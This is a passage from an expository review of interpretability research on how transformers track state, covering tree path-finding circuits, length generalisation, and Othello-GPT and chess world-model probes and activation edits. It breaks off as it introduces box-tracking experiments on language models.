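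So the network approximates a step-by-step calculation without carrying it out in steps. Attention adds up evidence that the exact calculation would combine in a more complicated way, and the MLP corrects the result, so this isn't the exact parallel composition of a scan either. These networks had only one layer, so they couldn't work through the steps in sequence, but a deeper network might do more of the calculation that way.

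Larger language models also represent beliefs, even about processes they have never seen. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open language models (up to nine billion parameters) sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov models. The language models received no further training, so they had to work out each process from the prompt. Linear probes recovered the beliefs well (peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99). Interventions that preserved the correct belief left the predictions about as good as before, but substituting an unrelated belief made them much worse.

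The models therefore use something close to the belief. We don't know how they compute it, and their output was less accurate than the probes might suggest. The output of Qwen3.5-9B, the largest of the six, was typically about as accurate as that of a predictor that uses only the last four or so letters. The probes and some related tests indicate that the inner layers contained more information than the output used.

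### Climbing a tree one layer at a time

A transformer does work in serial steps on at least one small task. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) trained a six-layer network to write the path from the root of a tree to a goal node. Each tree had 16 numbered nodes, with at most two children per node. The prompt listed the connections in random order, then the goal, which was always a node without children, and then the root. The network got the whole path right on 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

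Suppose the correct path is 7, 3, 9, 12. In the first layer, attention copies the parent's number to the child's position in each connection, so one position now holds the pair 9→12. It also copies the goal, 12, to the last position in the prompt, where the network makes its prediction. In the second layer, attention at this last position finds the connection that ends in 12 and copies 9 from it. The third layer finds the connection that ends in 9 and copies 3, and the fourth copies 7, where the path begins. The network now has the whole path and can output 3, the next step after 7.

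Brinkmann and colleagues tested whether a head only fetches the node at a particular distance above the goal. They replaced the head's output with its output on a different tree that had the same node at that distance. If the head does nothing else, the replacement should not affect performance. For paths of up to five connections, the network performed nearly as well as before.

The network could take serial steps here for reasons that don't apply to a long list of permutations. The tree never changes and the prompt describes all of it, so after the first layer every connection is ready to look up. All the later steps take place at one position, so each layer can use the previous layer's result. Every node also has only one parent, which leaves no choices on the way up, while going down from the root would mean trying several branches. The network therefore works backwards from the goal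 and doesn't simulate the walk it is about to describe.

These steps can cover at most five connections, one for each layer after the first. For longer paths, the network starts similar chains from other nodes, at positions in the prompt whose own contents it no longer needs. It then joins these pieces to the main chain, a limited form of parallel composition that lets it climb several levels at once. When the researchers replaced the activations at these positions with those from another tree, predictions were unaffected for paths of up to four connections and hardly changed for paths of five, but became considerably worse for longer paths.

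The last two layers also apply a heuristic that raises the probability of the current node's children and lowers that of nodes without children. No path continues past a childless node, so this often leaves the right choice, especially in trees with long paths, which tend to have fewer branches. The network thus uses serial steps, parallel chains and this heuristic, depending on how far away the goal is.

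The task gets easier as the network writes down the path, because each new node is closer to the goal. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) studies one-layer transformers that write out all their steps. To find the path from root to goal, such a network first writes the path from the goal up to the root and then reverses it.

### Data needs and longer sequences

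If a network learned a single update and applied it repeatedly, training on short sequences would also help it somewhat with long ones. To test for this, Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026), in *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, used more than 200,000 training runs to search for the smallest number of examples from which different networks could reliably learn a task.

One task was to sum a sequence of up to 20 numbers and give the remainder after division by five. When the training data gave the running total next to each number, a six-layer transformer needed about two million examples, while an LSTM, a standard recurrent network, needed 80 examples. The transformer needed only about 1,700 when it could write the totals one after another after the whole input and read its own earlier results. The LSTM needed 68,000 in that format, probably because it had to remember the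 whole input before it could start writing.

To measure how much networks reuse across lengths, Ebrahimi and colleagues defined a sharing factor

κ = (N₂ + N₃ + … + N_L) / N_joint,

where N₂ is the number of examples needed to learn only sequences of length 2, and so on up to the maximum length L, and N_joint is the number needed to learn all these lengths together. If κ is well above 1, practice at one length helps with the others. In their preferred formats, the recurrent networks had values far above 1. Transformers stayed around 1 or below, and those that wrote out the totals reached only 0.28. It would have taken less than a third as much data to train a separate transformer for every length.

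Ebrahimi and colleagues conclude that transformers largely learn separate solutions for different lengths. The amount of data a model needs is indirect evidence about its mechanism, but the conclusion fits the sharp drop in accuracy that Li and colleagues saw when permutation networks were given sequences slightly longer than those in training. An ideal scan could use the same operation at every length, so the trained networks are probably less general than the scan algorithm they resemble.

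*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) introduces StateBench, a test of how well such solutions extend to much longer inputs. In its four kinds of problem, variables either never change, take new values, increase by a given amount and wrap round, or swap values. The researchers trained networks with 275 million parameters on sequences of 8 to 256 assignments and tested them on up to 64,000.

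Transformers learned the first two kinds well at the training lengths. On longer problems, they got worse either immediately or after about ten times the training length, depending on how they encoded position. They never fully learned the problems with swaps, even at the training lengths. Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent design, solved the first three kinds perfectly at every length. It also learned swaps at the training lengths, and the version that can reverse the sign of a stored value still solved them at up to about ten times that length.

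Li and colleagues had more success with transformers on permutations, but their networks received the correct order after every event, whereas the StateBench networks had to learn from the final values. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (Siems, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026) turned permutations into program traces in which print commands reveal some of the values along the way. Suitable recurrent networks did very well on these traces, but transformers still failed, so revealing the state occasionally may not be enough for transformers to learn the task.

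StateBench also includes results for Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5 and two versions of GPT-6. All of them did well when variables stayed fixed or took new values. On problems with increments or swaps, their accuracy fell as the inputs grew, reaching chance somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. These scores don't show which algorithm the models use, but the models failed on the problems that require more than remembering each variable's latest value.

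In *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?* (2026), larger transformers of fixed depth did little better on sequences longer than those in training. Recurrence helped considerably if the operations and positions were encoded suitably, but accuracy still approached chance on much longer sequences. Running the recurrent networks for some extra loops improved their results further, which suggests that they were gradually refining an answer rather than using one loop for each event.

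## Board games learned from move lists: is the board represented?

The networks trained on permutations and hidden Markov processes had small states to track, such as the order of five objects or three probabilities. An Othello board is a far larger state, and one move can change many of its squares. Researchers have used Othello, checkers and chess to test whether a network trained only on move lists learns to represent the board.

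### One move, several lines

After the opening D3, C5, D6, Black has discs on D3, D4, D5, D6 and E4, and White has discs on C5 and E5. Suppose White now plays E3. The rule for turning discs applies separately in each of the eight directions from the new disc. The black disc on E4 turns white because it lies between E3 and the white disc on E5. The black disc on D4 also turns white, because it lies diagonally between E3 and the white disc on C5. If Black replies with F3, both E3 and E4 turn black, each along a different line. Up to six discs can turn along a single line.

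A move turns discs only along lines that start at the new disc. The black disc on D5 sits between white discs on C5 and E5, but it stays black because White has not placed a disc at either end since D5 last turned. The colours therefore depend on the order of the moves as well as on who placed a disc where, and whether a disc turns can depend on other discs that have turned several times.

Two other rules affect the experiments. A filled square never becomes empty again, so the move list directly shows which squares are empty. A player with no legal move has to pass, and the list does not include passes.

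### Reading and editing the board

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer network, Othello-GPT, on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. The network received each move as one of 60 arbitrary symbols, with no indication that C4 is next to C5 or that a board exists. The move it predicted as most likely was illegal in 0.01% of positions, compared with 93% for an untrained network. A version trained on about 140,000 games between human players predicted an illegal move 5% of the time.

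Memorisation can't explain this accuracy. The researchers trained another copy of the model on data that left out every game starting with C5, one of Black's four possible first moves. This removed a quarter of all possible games, but the error rate on games missing from the training data was still 0.02%.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong more than 20% of the time at every layer, not much better than their error of about 27% on an untrained network. With one hidden layer, the probes' error fell to 1.7% at the seventh layer, compared with about 26% on the untrained network. They concluded that the network represents the board in a nonlinear form.

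To test whether the network uses this information, they edited it. They chose one square, changed its colour in a target board B′, and adjusted the activations x in small steps until the probe p read B′ from them:

x ← x − α ∂L(p(x), B′)/∂x,

where L measures how far the probe's reading is from B′ and α sets the size of the step. The move list stayed the same. In the position after D3, C5, D6, for example, changing E4 from black to white would make C2, C4 and C6 legal for White, in addition to the four moves that already are. A network that relies on its internal board should now predict those three moves as well.

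Li and colleagues compared the network's top N predictions with the N legal moves on the edited board, counting illegal moves that appeared and legal moves that were missing as errors. Over 1,000 cases, the edits reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. In another 1,000 cases, where no legal game could reach the edited board, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The second result is especially strong evidence because no training game could have contained the right continuation.

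However, the researchers had to edit the last position at one layer and again at every later layer. In one of their examples, the layer after the first edit restored the square's original colour, and this stopped only after further edits. Later layers evidently still had access to unedited information about the square.

The same technique can show which squares a prediction depends on. For the network trained on random games, these were almost always the squares that made the move legal. Many other squares also affected the predictions of the network trained on human games, as one would expect if it had learned something about which legal moves good players choose.

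### Mine and yours

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that the same network does represent the board linearly. Linear probes had been about 75% accurate when trained to classify each disc as black or white. Their accuracy rose to as much as 99.6% when the labels were changed to "mine" for discs belonging to the player about to move and "yours" for the opponent's.

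A little arithmetic explains the difference. Let c be 1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, and let t be 1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. Then

m = c × t

is 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours". If the network stores m, a probe can recover the colour only by multiplying by t again, which a linear probe can't do. On its own, m is little help, because t alternates from move to move and a disc that reads as "mine" is black about half the time. A probe with a hidden layer can combine m and t, which is why the first study needed one.

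The relative code suits the game because a move is legal if it starts a line of "yours" that ends in "mine", whichever colour is to play, so one set of weights can serve both players. The code also makes the represented board much simpler to edit. Nanda and colleagues added a single vector to the activations at each layer, which cut the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10 when they changed a disc's colour and from 2.73 to 0.02 when they erased a disc.

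Labelling discs "mine" or "yours" also affects how a network could step the board forward. A black disc on D5 is "yours" when White is to move and "mine" one move later, even if nobody flips it. A network that updated its previous board would therefore have to reverse every disc's label at every move, then account for the discs that were flipped. Nanda and colleagues found attention heads that attend only to every other move, and so to one player's moves. These heads would help a network rebuild the board from the current player's side at each move, though finding them doesn't prove that the network does so.

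With 64 squares and three labels, linear probes describe the board by 192 separate directions. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, found that these directions share parts. Their probe learns one vector r for each square and one vector f for each label. It turns the activations into a table of numbers B and scores the claim that square s has label c as

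rₛᵀ B f꜀.

This probe was about as accurate as the linear ones but used little more than half as many parameters, so the network seems to combine a code for squares with a code for labels. Edits based on it left almost no errors, even when Lee and colleagues changed several squares at once. But they tried many edit strengths for each test case, which makes success easier than with one fixed strength.

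### How much of the board needs no flips?

A probe's accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing how much of the board is easy to predict. Empty squares are easy because identifying them only requires gathering the moves played so far. Nanda and colleagues reported that a probe could tell empty squares from filled ones 98.9% of the time after the network's first attention step. Many filled squares are also easy to predict because they still have the colour they started with.

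In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) trained classifiers to predict a square's label from summaries of the move list made without simulating flips, and called their accuracy the floor. Accuracy was 62% when the summary gave only the square's position and the number of moves played. Adding whether one of the last four moves was on that square, and how far away the latest move was, raised it to 66%. The richest summary also recorded whether anyone had ever played on the square, which player, and how long ago. This is equivalent to the board as it would look if discs never flipped, and it gave 80%. Always guessing the most common label would give 46%.

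After the opening D3, C5, D6, the board without flips is wrong only about D4, because D5 has turned back to black. The errors build up as the game goes on, and the classifier was right on 64% of filled squares.

Garg then trained new probes on Othello-GPT and compared them with this floor:

| Labels | Floor without flips | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, white, empty | 80% | 74% | 89% |
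| Mine, yours, empty | 81% | 99% | 98% |

The share of the possible improvement that a probe achieves is

U = (probe accuracy − floor) / (1 − floor),

since the moves determine the board completely and a perfect reader would score 1. For black and white, the linear probe falls below the floor, so its accuracy is no evidence that the network computes flips. The nonlinear probe covers 45% of the gap. With "mine" and "yours", the linear probe covers 92%.

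Garg also gave linear probes both the summary and the activations. For black and white, adding the activations did not improve accuracy over the summary alone. For "mine" and "yours", it raised accuracy from 81% to 99%. The activations therefore encode the effect of flips in a form that a linear probe can read.

Most of the original claim still holds. The 45% for the nonlinear probe is probably an underestimate, because Garg trained on only about 4,700 positions per square. If the same floor applies to the first study's test games, that study's nonlinear probe, which was 98.3% accurate, covered about nine tenths of the gap. But the comparison with an untrained network was a weak test, since probes on that network scored only about 74% and a summary that ignores flips scores higher. A summary that guessed roughly which discs had flipped would set an even higher floor, and nobody has ruled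 out that such approximate rules explain part of the probes' success.

### What edits add to probes

Even a probe that beats a strict baseline shows only that the board is present in the activations. The edits show that later layers use it, because the predicted moves changed to fit the edited board while the move list stayed the same.

Even if editing the represented board changes the network's predictions, they may also depend on other things. Nanda and colleagues compared the earliest layer at which probes read all 64 squares correctly with the earliest at which the predicted moves were all correct. From about the middle of the game, the moves were sometimes correct at an earlier layer than the board, and this became more common towards the end. Late in the game most empty squares are legal moves, so a simpler rule may often be enough. Yet edits still worked in the second half of the game,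 reducing errors from 1.99 to 0.11. They suggest that the network contains several circuits, or that it makes quick early guesses and later refines them using the board.

Predictions also get less reliable late in the game. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) measured the total probability the network gives to illegal moves, which was low at first but rose to 7.1% by the last moves. This is compatible with the first study's 0.01% error rate, which counted only the most probable move.

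### Other networks and other rules

Several teams have repeated or extended the Othello work. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello moves, including GPT-2, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. When trained on all the random games, every model predicted an illegal move less than 0.1% of the time. When predicting two moves in a row, the models made errors in about 3 to 6% of cases. Pretraining on ordinary text didn't help much and often made the models worse at the game.

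The study tested whether one model's activations could be mapped onto another's, rather than probing for individual squares. After alignment, the similarity between pairs of models ranged from about 69% to 97%. Yuan and Søgaard consider this stronger evidence for a learned board than the earlier probes, but it seems weaker, because two models could have similar activations if both record the same list of moves. The aligned models had also trained on only 20,000 games. With that many random games, 24% to 38% of their predicted moves were illegal, so whatever they shared can't have been a reliable account of the position.

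In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained networks on an even mixture of two games, so that the same moves could lead to different boards. They used three variants of Othello. In NoMidFlip, only the two outermost discs of an enclosed line flip. In DelFlank, enclosed discs are removed from the board. The third variant keeps the rules of Othello but scrambles the symbols for the squares.

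The networks represented both boards in much the same way. Probes trained on one game could edit the board of the other nearly as well as probes trained on that other game. With scrambled symbols, the two sets of probe directions looked unrelated at first (a similarity of 0.03), but a single rotation raised the similarity to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions after such a rotation. So the representation of the board doesn't depend on which symbol stands for which square.

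The network trained on both standard Othello and NoMidFlip also had to represent which rules were in force. Chawla and colleagues traced this to a small circuit in the fourth and fifth layers. They gave the network move lists that were legal in both games and measured the probability it put on next moves that only one game allowed. Before steering, 48% of that probability went to standard Othello moves. Steering the circuit one way raised the share to 68%, and steering it the other way lowered it to 1%. These results come from one small network design that learned only two games at a time.

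The evidence from checkers is more limited. In *CheckersGPT*, Joshi, Sharma and Modi (2024) trained small networks to predict games one character at a time. In the eight-layer network, linear probes read the board better at deeper layers, with up to about 88% accuracy, and did better than probes on a network with random weights. Probes worked about as well on a network trained on random games, although it rarely produced a fully legal game, so a readable board does not prove that a network uses it to predict moves. Joshi and colleagues did not test this by editing the networks' activations, and they describe their results as a hint.

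### Chess from the text of human games

Work on chess began before Othello-GPT. In *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021) noted that a suitable notation lets researchers test for the board without training a probe. If each move is written as a start square and an end square, for example, a prompt can stop after the start square, and the network then predicts where the piece on that square will go. Their networks predicted legal moves with high accuracy and appeared to track the pieces, but they did not study how the networks represented the pieces internally.

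*Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) examines the internals of networks trained on human chess games. Nanda and colleagues' vector edits had worked poorly on the Othello network trained on human games, which raised the question of whether networks represent the board internally only when trained on huge collections of random games. Karvonen suspected that the collection of human Othello games was too small, and trained networks on 16 million human chess games, 120 times as many. The networks read the games one character at a time, in the usual notation ("1.e4 e5 2.Nf3").

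The larger network, with 16 layers, made legal moves 99.8% of the time. A linear probe classified each square as empty or as one of six kinds of piece in either colour, 13 possibilities in all. It was right 99.6% of the time, compared with 75% on an untrained network. Karvonen did not compute a floor like Garg's, so it is hard to say how much of this accuracy would be explained by simple facts about the move list.

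The edits are more informative. Karvonen took a piece the network was about to move and subtracted the vector for that piece on its square. Without the edit, only about 41% of the network's moves would have been legal on a board without the piece, mostly because it kept moving the missing piece. With the edit, 92% were legal. The edit was less precise than in Othello, since removing one pawn also made the positions of other pawns less distinct.

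The chess networks also represented player skill, which is not part of the board state. A probe distinguished games by players with Elo ratings (a measure of playing strength) below 1550 from games by players rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69% on an untrained network. Most players in the data were rated between 1550 and 1900. Representing skill helps predict moves because strong and weak players choose different moves in the same position.

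Karvonen derived a "skill" vector from the contrast between strong and weak players' games and tested its effect in games against the weakest level of Stockfish, a chess program. In normal games, adding the vector raised the larger network's win rate only from 70% to 72%, while subtracting it cut the rate to 12%. When each game began with 20 random moves, adding the vector had a much larger effect, raising the win rate from 17% to 43%. This may be because random openings resemble the play of weak players, so the network predicts weak moves to follow even though it could predict better ones.

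### A board need not come from the previous board

In these games a network can thus hold an accurate board and use it to predict moves. This does not establish that it computes each board by updating the last one. One of Nanda and colleagues' findings seems to support updating, since linear probes could also read which discs the latest move had flipped. Subtracting this "flipped" signal for one disc shifted the predictions towards those for a board on which that disc had not flipped, and errors fell from 1.69 to 0.49. A program that steps the game forward would need this information, because the flipped discs are a large part of the difference between one board and the next.

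But Othello-GPT has too few layers to apply such differences one after another through a whole game, as Nanda and colleagues also point out. The signal could just as well be a by-product of computing the current board in some other way.

The edits don't show whether the model steps the board forward either. Li and colleagues, like Lee and colleagues, edited the activations only at the last move in the list and then looked at the next prediction. This tests what happens after the model has represented the board. To test for stepping, a researcher would have to edit the represented board at one move and check whether the change carries over to the board represented at the next move.

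The MetaOthello networks used nearly the same code for the board in games with different rules for flipping discs, so the code reveals little about the rules behind the board. Cao and colleagues likewise argue that we learn little about how a network captures a game's dynamics by decoding the state. A network that works out all 64 squares from the move list at every turn, without using any earlier board, could produce the same probe scores and respond to the same edits as one that updates the previous board.

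## How Othello-GPT computes the board

Othello-GPT's computation has two parts. It computes a representation of the board from the list of moves, then uses that representation to predict which moves are legal. In *OthelloGPT Learned a Bag of Heuristics* (2024), Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues tried to reverse-engineer both parts. Their best guess was that the network works out the board by adding up many independent rules, each covering a few squares, rather than by following a single procedure.

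The network's layers are numbered from 0 to 7. Each layer's MLP has 2,048 units, called neurons, and L1N421 is neuron 421 in layer 1.

### Which squares are empty

Empty squares are the easiest part of the board to compute. According to *How OthelloGPT computes that cells are blank*, a note that accompanies the report, each of the 60 playable squares has a neuron in layer 0 that fires when someone has just played there. Attention carries the same information to later positions. One head in layer 0 attends to the previous move, another to the move before that, and others to all of one player's earlier moves.

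Nanda and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion from the network's weights. For each played move, the first attention heads write a vector that points largely opposite to the direction for "empty" on that square (a similarity of −0.86, where −1 would be exactly opposite). Which squares are empty doesn't depend on the order of the moves, so the network doesn't need to step the board forward to work this out.

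### A rule that is usually right

Colours are harder to compute, and the best-documented rule for them is the one neuron L1N421 follows. The squares A4, B4, C4 and D4 lie in a line inward from the edge of the board. The neuron fires if A4 was the last move and both B4 and C4 are filled. It then shifts the represented colours of B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". The player who has just moved is now the opponent, so the shift is correct whenever the move at A4 has enclosed those discs.

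*How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, another note from the project, traces the inputs to neuron L1N421. The layer-0 neuron for A4 excites it. A second neuron, L0N377, inhibits it when A4 is played while B4 is still empty. Three attention heads supply the information about B4. A similar check presumably exists for C4, but the note doesn't trace it.

The rule depends on whether B4 and C4 are filled but not on their colours, and a short game shows how that can go wrong. Suppose the moves are C4, C5, B6, B5, B4, A7, C6, D6, F6, A4. White's last move is legal because it encloses the black disc on B5 between A4 and C6. Along the line through B4, however, there is no white disc at the far end, so nothing flips:

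| | A4 | B4 | C4 | D4 | E4 | F4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disc after the move | white | black | black | black | black | none |
| Correct label, with Black to move | yours | mine | mine | mine | mine | empty |
| Direction of the rule's shift | | yours | yours | yours | | |

The neuron fired in 44 of the project's 50 test games. In the other six, B4 or C4 was still empty. Both squares were "yours" in 37 of the 44 games, but in the other seven at least one was "mine" and the rule wrongly shifted it toward "yours". The model had corrected all seven errors by layer 4. In one game where both squares were "mine", the probe classified them as "yours" after layer 2, was inconclusive after layer 3, and classified them correctly after layer 4.

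The rule is also just one of several influences on these squares. In the position where the researchers first noticed it, it accounted for 20 to 25% of the change in C4's represented colour in layer 1. Two other neurons that shift squares in the same line contributed about another 30%. More generally, Lin and colleagues saw the represented colours swing back and forth over the early layers, as expected if the network adds up rules that often conflict. They traced only one colour rule in this much detail, and they present the extension to the whole board as a conjecture.

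### What attention contributes

Attention supplies the move history that such rules need. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu, 2023) sorted the heads of an eight-layer Othello network by where they attend. In the third and fourth layers, almost every head attended either only to the moves of the player about to move or only to the opponent's. Heads in early layers attended to moves from the whole game, while those in later layers concentrated on the most recent ones.

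Maar (2025), in *Exploring How OthelloGPT Computes Its World Model*, proposed that these heads copy each square's colour from earlier moves. Let m be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours". The proposal is then roughly that, for each square, attention in layer l computes

mₜ⁽ˡ⁾ ≈ Σₛ wₛ (−1)ᵗ⁻ˢ mₛ⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾,

where s runs over earlier moves and the weights wₛ are larger for recent moves and for moves that flipped the disc. The factor (−1)ᵗ⁻ˢ is needed because "mine" becomes "yours" at every turn, which would explain why each head keeps to one player's moves. The MLP then has to add the discs that the latest move flipped.

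This mechanism can correct mistakes. In Maar's example, the network had the wrong colour for D3 at one move. D3 had flipped two moves earlier, and attention to that move restored the right colour. To test the idea, Maar kept only the parts of the activations that encode "mine", "yours" and "flipped", along with an average background. The colours that attention then wrote for filled squares matched those in the intact network 82% of the time. Maar calls the account a rough approximation.

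If this account is right, Othello-GPT does something between stepping and applying separate rules. Each layer uses many earlier boards at once, but in the unfinished form computed by the layer below, because the finished boards arrive too late. Maar also found that at each layer the represented board was very accurate up to some point in the game and then got worse. This pattern would appear if the network advanced the board by several moves per layer, but also if later boards were simply harder to compute.

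Maar tried and failed to explain the flips by assigning neurons to exact rules, each specifying a direction, a number of discs to flip and the disc that closes the line. When Maar switched off all the neurons in a layer but those whose rules applied, the network flipped discs no better than with all of them switched off, except in the later layers, where many neurons had stayed on. Maar considers this mild evidence against the idea that individual neurons carry out readable rules, though a bug in the code could also explain the result. I think it is stronger evidence against exact rules than against crude, overlapping ones. L1N421 would not fit Maar's scheme, because it fires whether or not a disc closes the line.

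### One layer is enough for a rough board

Hazineh and colleagues also trained much smaller networks, and even one with a single layer and a single attention head predicted legal moves about 95% of the time. Probes on the first layer did about equally well in networks with one, four or eight layers. In the eight-layer network, they were right on 90.8% of squares, compared with about 81% for Garg's summary of the move list without flips. One layer therefore seems to close about half the gap to a perfect board, although it has no earlier board to update. The comparison is loose because the two studies used different probes and games.

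However, the one-layer networks did not use this board, since editing it did not change their predictions to match the edit. In a four-layer network with one head per layer, the edits worked about as well as in the eight-layer one. In the eight-layer network, they worked best in the middle layers and had no effect in the last two, presumably because earlier layers had already extracted the relevant information from the board.

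### From the board to the legal moves

The second part of the computation is easier to describe exactly. After D3, C5, D6, for example, either of two lines makes E3 legal for White, one through E4 to E5 and one through D4 to C5. From White's side,

legal(E3) = E3 empty AND [(E4 yours AND E5 mine) OR (D4 yours AND C5 mine) OR …],

with one bracket for every line that could make the move legal. Lin and colleagues call such a line a board pattern and count 1,036 of them.

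They looked for neurons that fire when a pattern is present and scored them by F1, which combines two measures. Precision p is the share of a neuron's firings in which the pattern is really there, and recall r is the share of the pattern's appearances in which the neuron fires:

F1 = 2pr / (p + r).

Suppose a pattern appears in 100 positions, and a neuron fires in 99 of them and in one other position. Precision, recall and F1 are then all 0.99. Accuracy would be misleading for a rare pattern, because a neuron that never fired would still be right almost all the time. Many neurons respond to several patterns that make the same move legal, so the researchers scored each neuron on that whole group of patterns.

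Neurons in layers 4 to 6 matched 75.2% of the patterns with an F1 above 0.99, and 90.6% with an F1 above 0.9. These shares may understate the coverage. The total of 1,036 patterns matches the number of possible lines on the board only if the count includes the 76 that start from the four central squares, where nobody can ever play. Without those 76, the shares would be about 81% and 98%.

To check that the network uses these neurons, Lin and colleagues switched them off in positions that contained their patterns. In layers 3 to 6, this lowered the probability of the corresponding move by 1.5% on average and hardly affected other moves. In layer 7, the last layer, it raised the probability by 15%, so the neurons there normally reduce it. Lin and colleagues suspect that this comes from training on random games, where the best prediction gives every legal move the same probability. Without this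 reduction, a move like E3, with two patterns in its favour, might get a higher probability than a move with only one.

Other neurons seem to be simple heuristics. Lin and colleagues found "clock neurons" that fire at certain stages of the game regardless of the moves played. Such a neuron could help because corner squares can't be played at the start and become more likely moves later.

### Finding rules automatically

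*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) extended the search with decision trees. A decision tree predicts a number, here a neuron's activity, from the answers to a series of yes-or-no questions. These trees used up to four questions in a row about the labels of squares, the latest move and the discs it flipped. In layer 5, they accounted for more than 70% of the variation in activity for each of 913 of the 2,048 neurons (45%).

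The other 55% may also include rules, because four questions are too few to check a long line, which can involve all eight squares of a row. The trees also start from the correct board, so they mainly show how neurons respond to a board and reveal little about how the network computed it. Most of the well-predicted neurons were in layers 5 and 6, where the network computes legal moves. The earlier layers appeared to build the board in a more distributed way.

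When Singh and colleagues replaced the well-predicted neurons with the output of their trees, the network still predicted legal moves accurately. When they instead removed the neurons or fixed them at their average values, performance dropped sharply. The trees therefore capture most of what these neurons contribute.

In a finer test, Singh and colleagues checked whether the neurons for one pattern matter only for that pattern. For each square, they chose two lines that could make a move there legal and switched off the neurons for one of them. The move's probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 29% of cases where only that line was present, compared with 9% where only the other line was present. Leaving out the 12 squares next to the centre widened the gap to 34% versus 8%. But in most cases the move kept more than a tenth of its probability, and the researchers conclude that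 they are missing other mechanisms.

### Do many rules make a world model?

Mitchell (2025), in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, accepts that the network's internal board affects its moves but doubts that it is an abstract world model. For Mitchell, such a model should be compressed and easy to apply to new questions, like a mechanical model of the solar system. A bag of heuristics is closer to Ptolemy's epicycles, which predicted the planets' positions fairly well by combining many circles. Mitchell also points out that rules tied to particular squares would be hard to adapt to a 10-by-10 board.

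*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) treats Othello-GPT as a compelling example of an internal model, and presents exploiting superficial statistics and continuously maintaining a representation of the board as alternatives. The work on heuristics suggests that the two can coexist, since a network can represent the board accurately and still compute it with rules that are only statistically right.

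The network is also more unified than "bag" implies, because its rules, however scattered, contribute to one shared board. Singh and colleagues removed the directions that a linear probe used to read the board and then trained a new probe. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, no better than chance, so there was no second copy of the board that the new probe could read.

On whether the rules amount to an algorithm, a commenter on Lin and colleagues' report suggested that a set of rules should count as one if a short description can generate all of them. The commenter compared the network to a circuit that adds two numbers in a fixed number of steps. Each part of the circuit does a trivial local check, and no part looks like an algorithm, but together they always give the right sum.

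I think the two parts of Othello-GPT differ by that standard. A few lines of code could list every board pattern by looping over squares, directions and lengths. A network with an exact detector for each pattern would therefore apply the definition of a legal move in parallel, and Othello-GPT comes close to doing this. Using separate neurons for separate squares may be wasteful, but it isn't a mistake.

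L1N421 is different because its output can be wrong even when all its inputs are right. Later layers might always repair such errors, making the whole computation exact even though its parts are not. Nobody has shown that they do, and the network does make occasional illegal predictions. Lin and colleagues did not rule out that the network has also learned a compact algorithm. They add that it may be much larger than Othello requires, with room for thousands of rules, and that a smaller network might have to find something more compact. Another commenter thought that a collection of heuristics might be close to the best this architecture allows.

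Sorting the network's errors by what happened earlier in the game could help show whether it uses crude rules or an exact parallel method. If it relies on crude rules, errors should cluster where those rules conflict with the true board, for example just after A4 when B4 and C4 are still "mine". An exact parallel method that ran out of layers should fail on long chains of flips in which each depends on the one before, even if the final position looks ordinary. Errors could also come from noise. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) shows that a network with a faithful internal street map can still make illegal moves when its signal for the current position is weak.

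Such errors are rare in ordinary play. Maar measured an error rate of 0.007% over 1,024 games, or about four illegal predictions. Sampling moves according to their probabilities produces more errors, and Cao and colleagues found at least one illegal move in 115 of 1,000 games generated this way. They sorted the illegal moves by the rule each one broke, such as the ban on playing on a filled square, but this doesn't distinguish between the three explanations. Researchers could also search for games that cause errors, as *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) does for chess, but such a search favours the errors that are easiest to provoke. The middle layers provide more errors to study, because a square's colour can be wrong there even when the final prediction is legal.

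## Objects in boxes, chained facts and written steps in language models

Representing the whole board at every move should help Othello-GPT, because the next move could be on almost any part of it. A full record of a story's facts should be less useful to a language model, because most of them may never come up again and a question at the end usually concerns only a few. Retrieving those few at query time could be enough to answer it.

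Tang and colleagues tested whether pretrained language models work this way, using stories about seven boxes numbered 0 to 6. Each story lists what the boxes contain, then describes up to 12 events that each put a new object into a box, remove an object or move one to another box. It ends with an unfinished sentence such as "Box 1 contains the", which the model has to complete. Most of the experiments used CodeLlama-13B, an open model with extra training on code, and the researchers repeated the main ones on the larger Llama-3.1-70B.

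### Before and after the question

They compared two pairs of hypotheses. The first pair concerns what the model does as it reads:

- H1: It updates a record of all seven boxes after every event.
- H2: It gathers information about a single box once the question names that box.

The second pair concerns how the model works out the contents of that box at the last word of the question:

- H3: It goes through the relevant events in order, handling later events in deeper layers.
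- H4: It handles them all in parallel.

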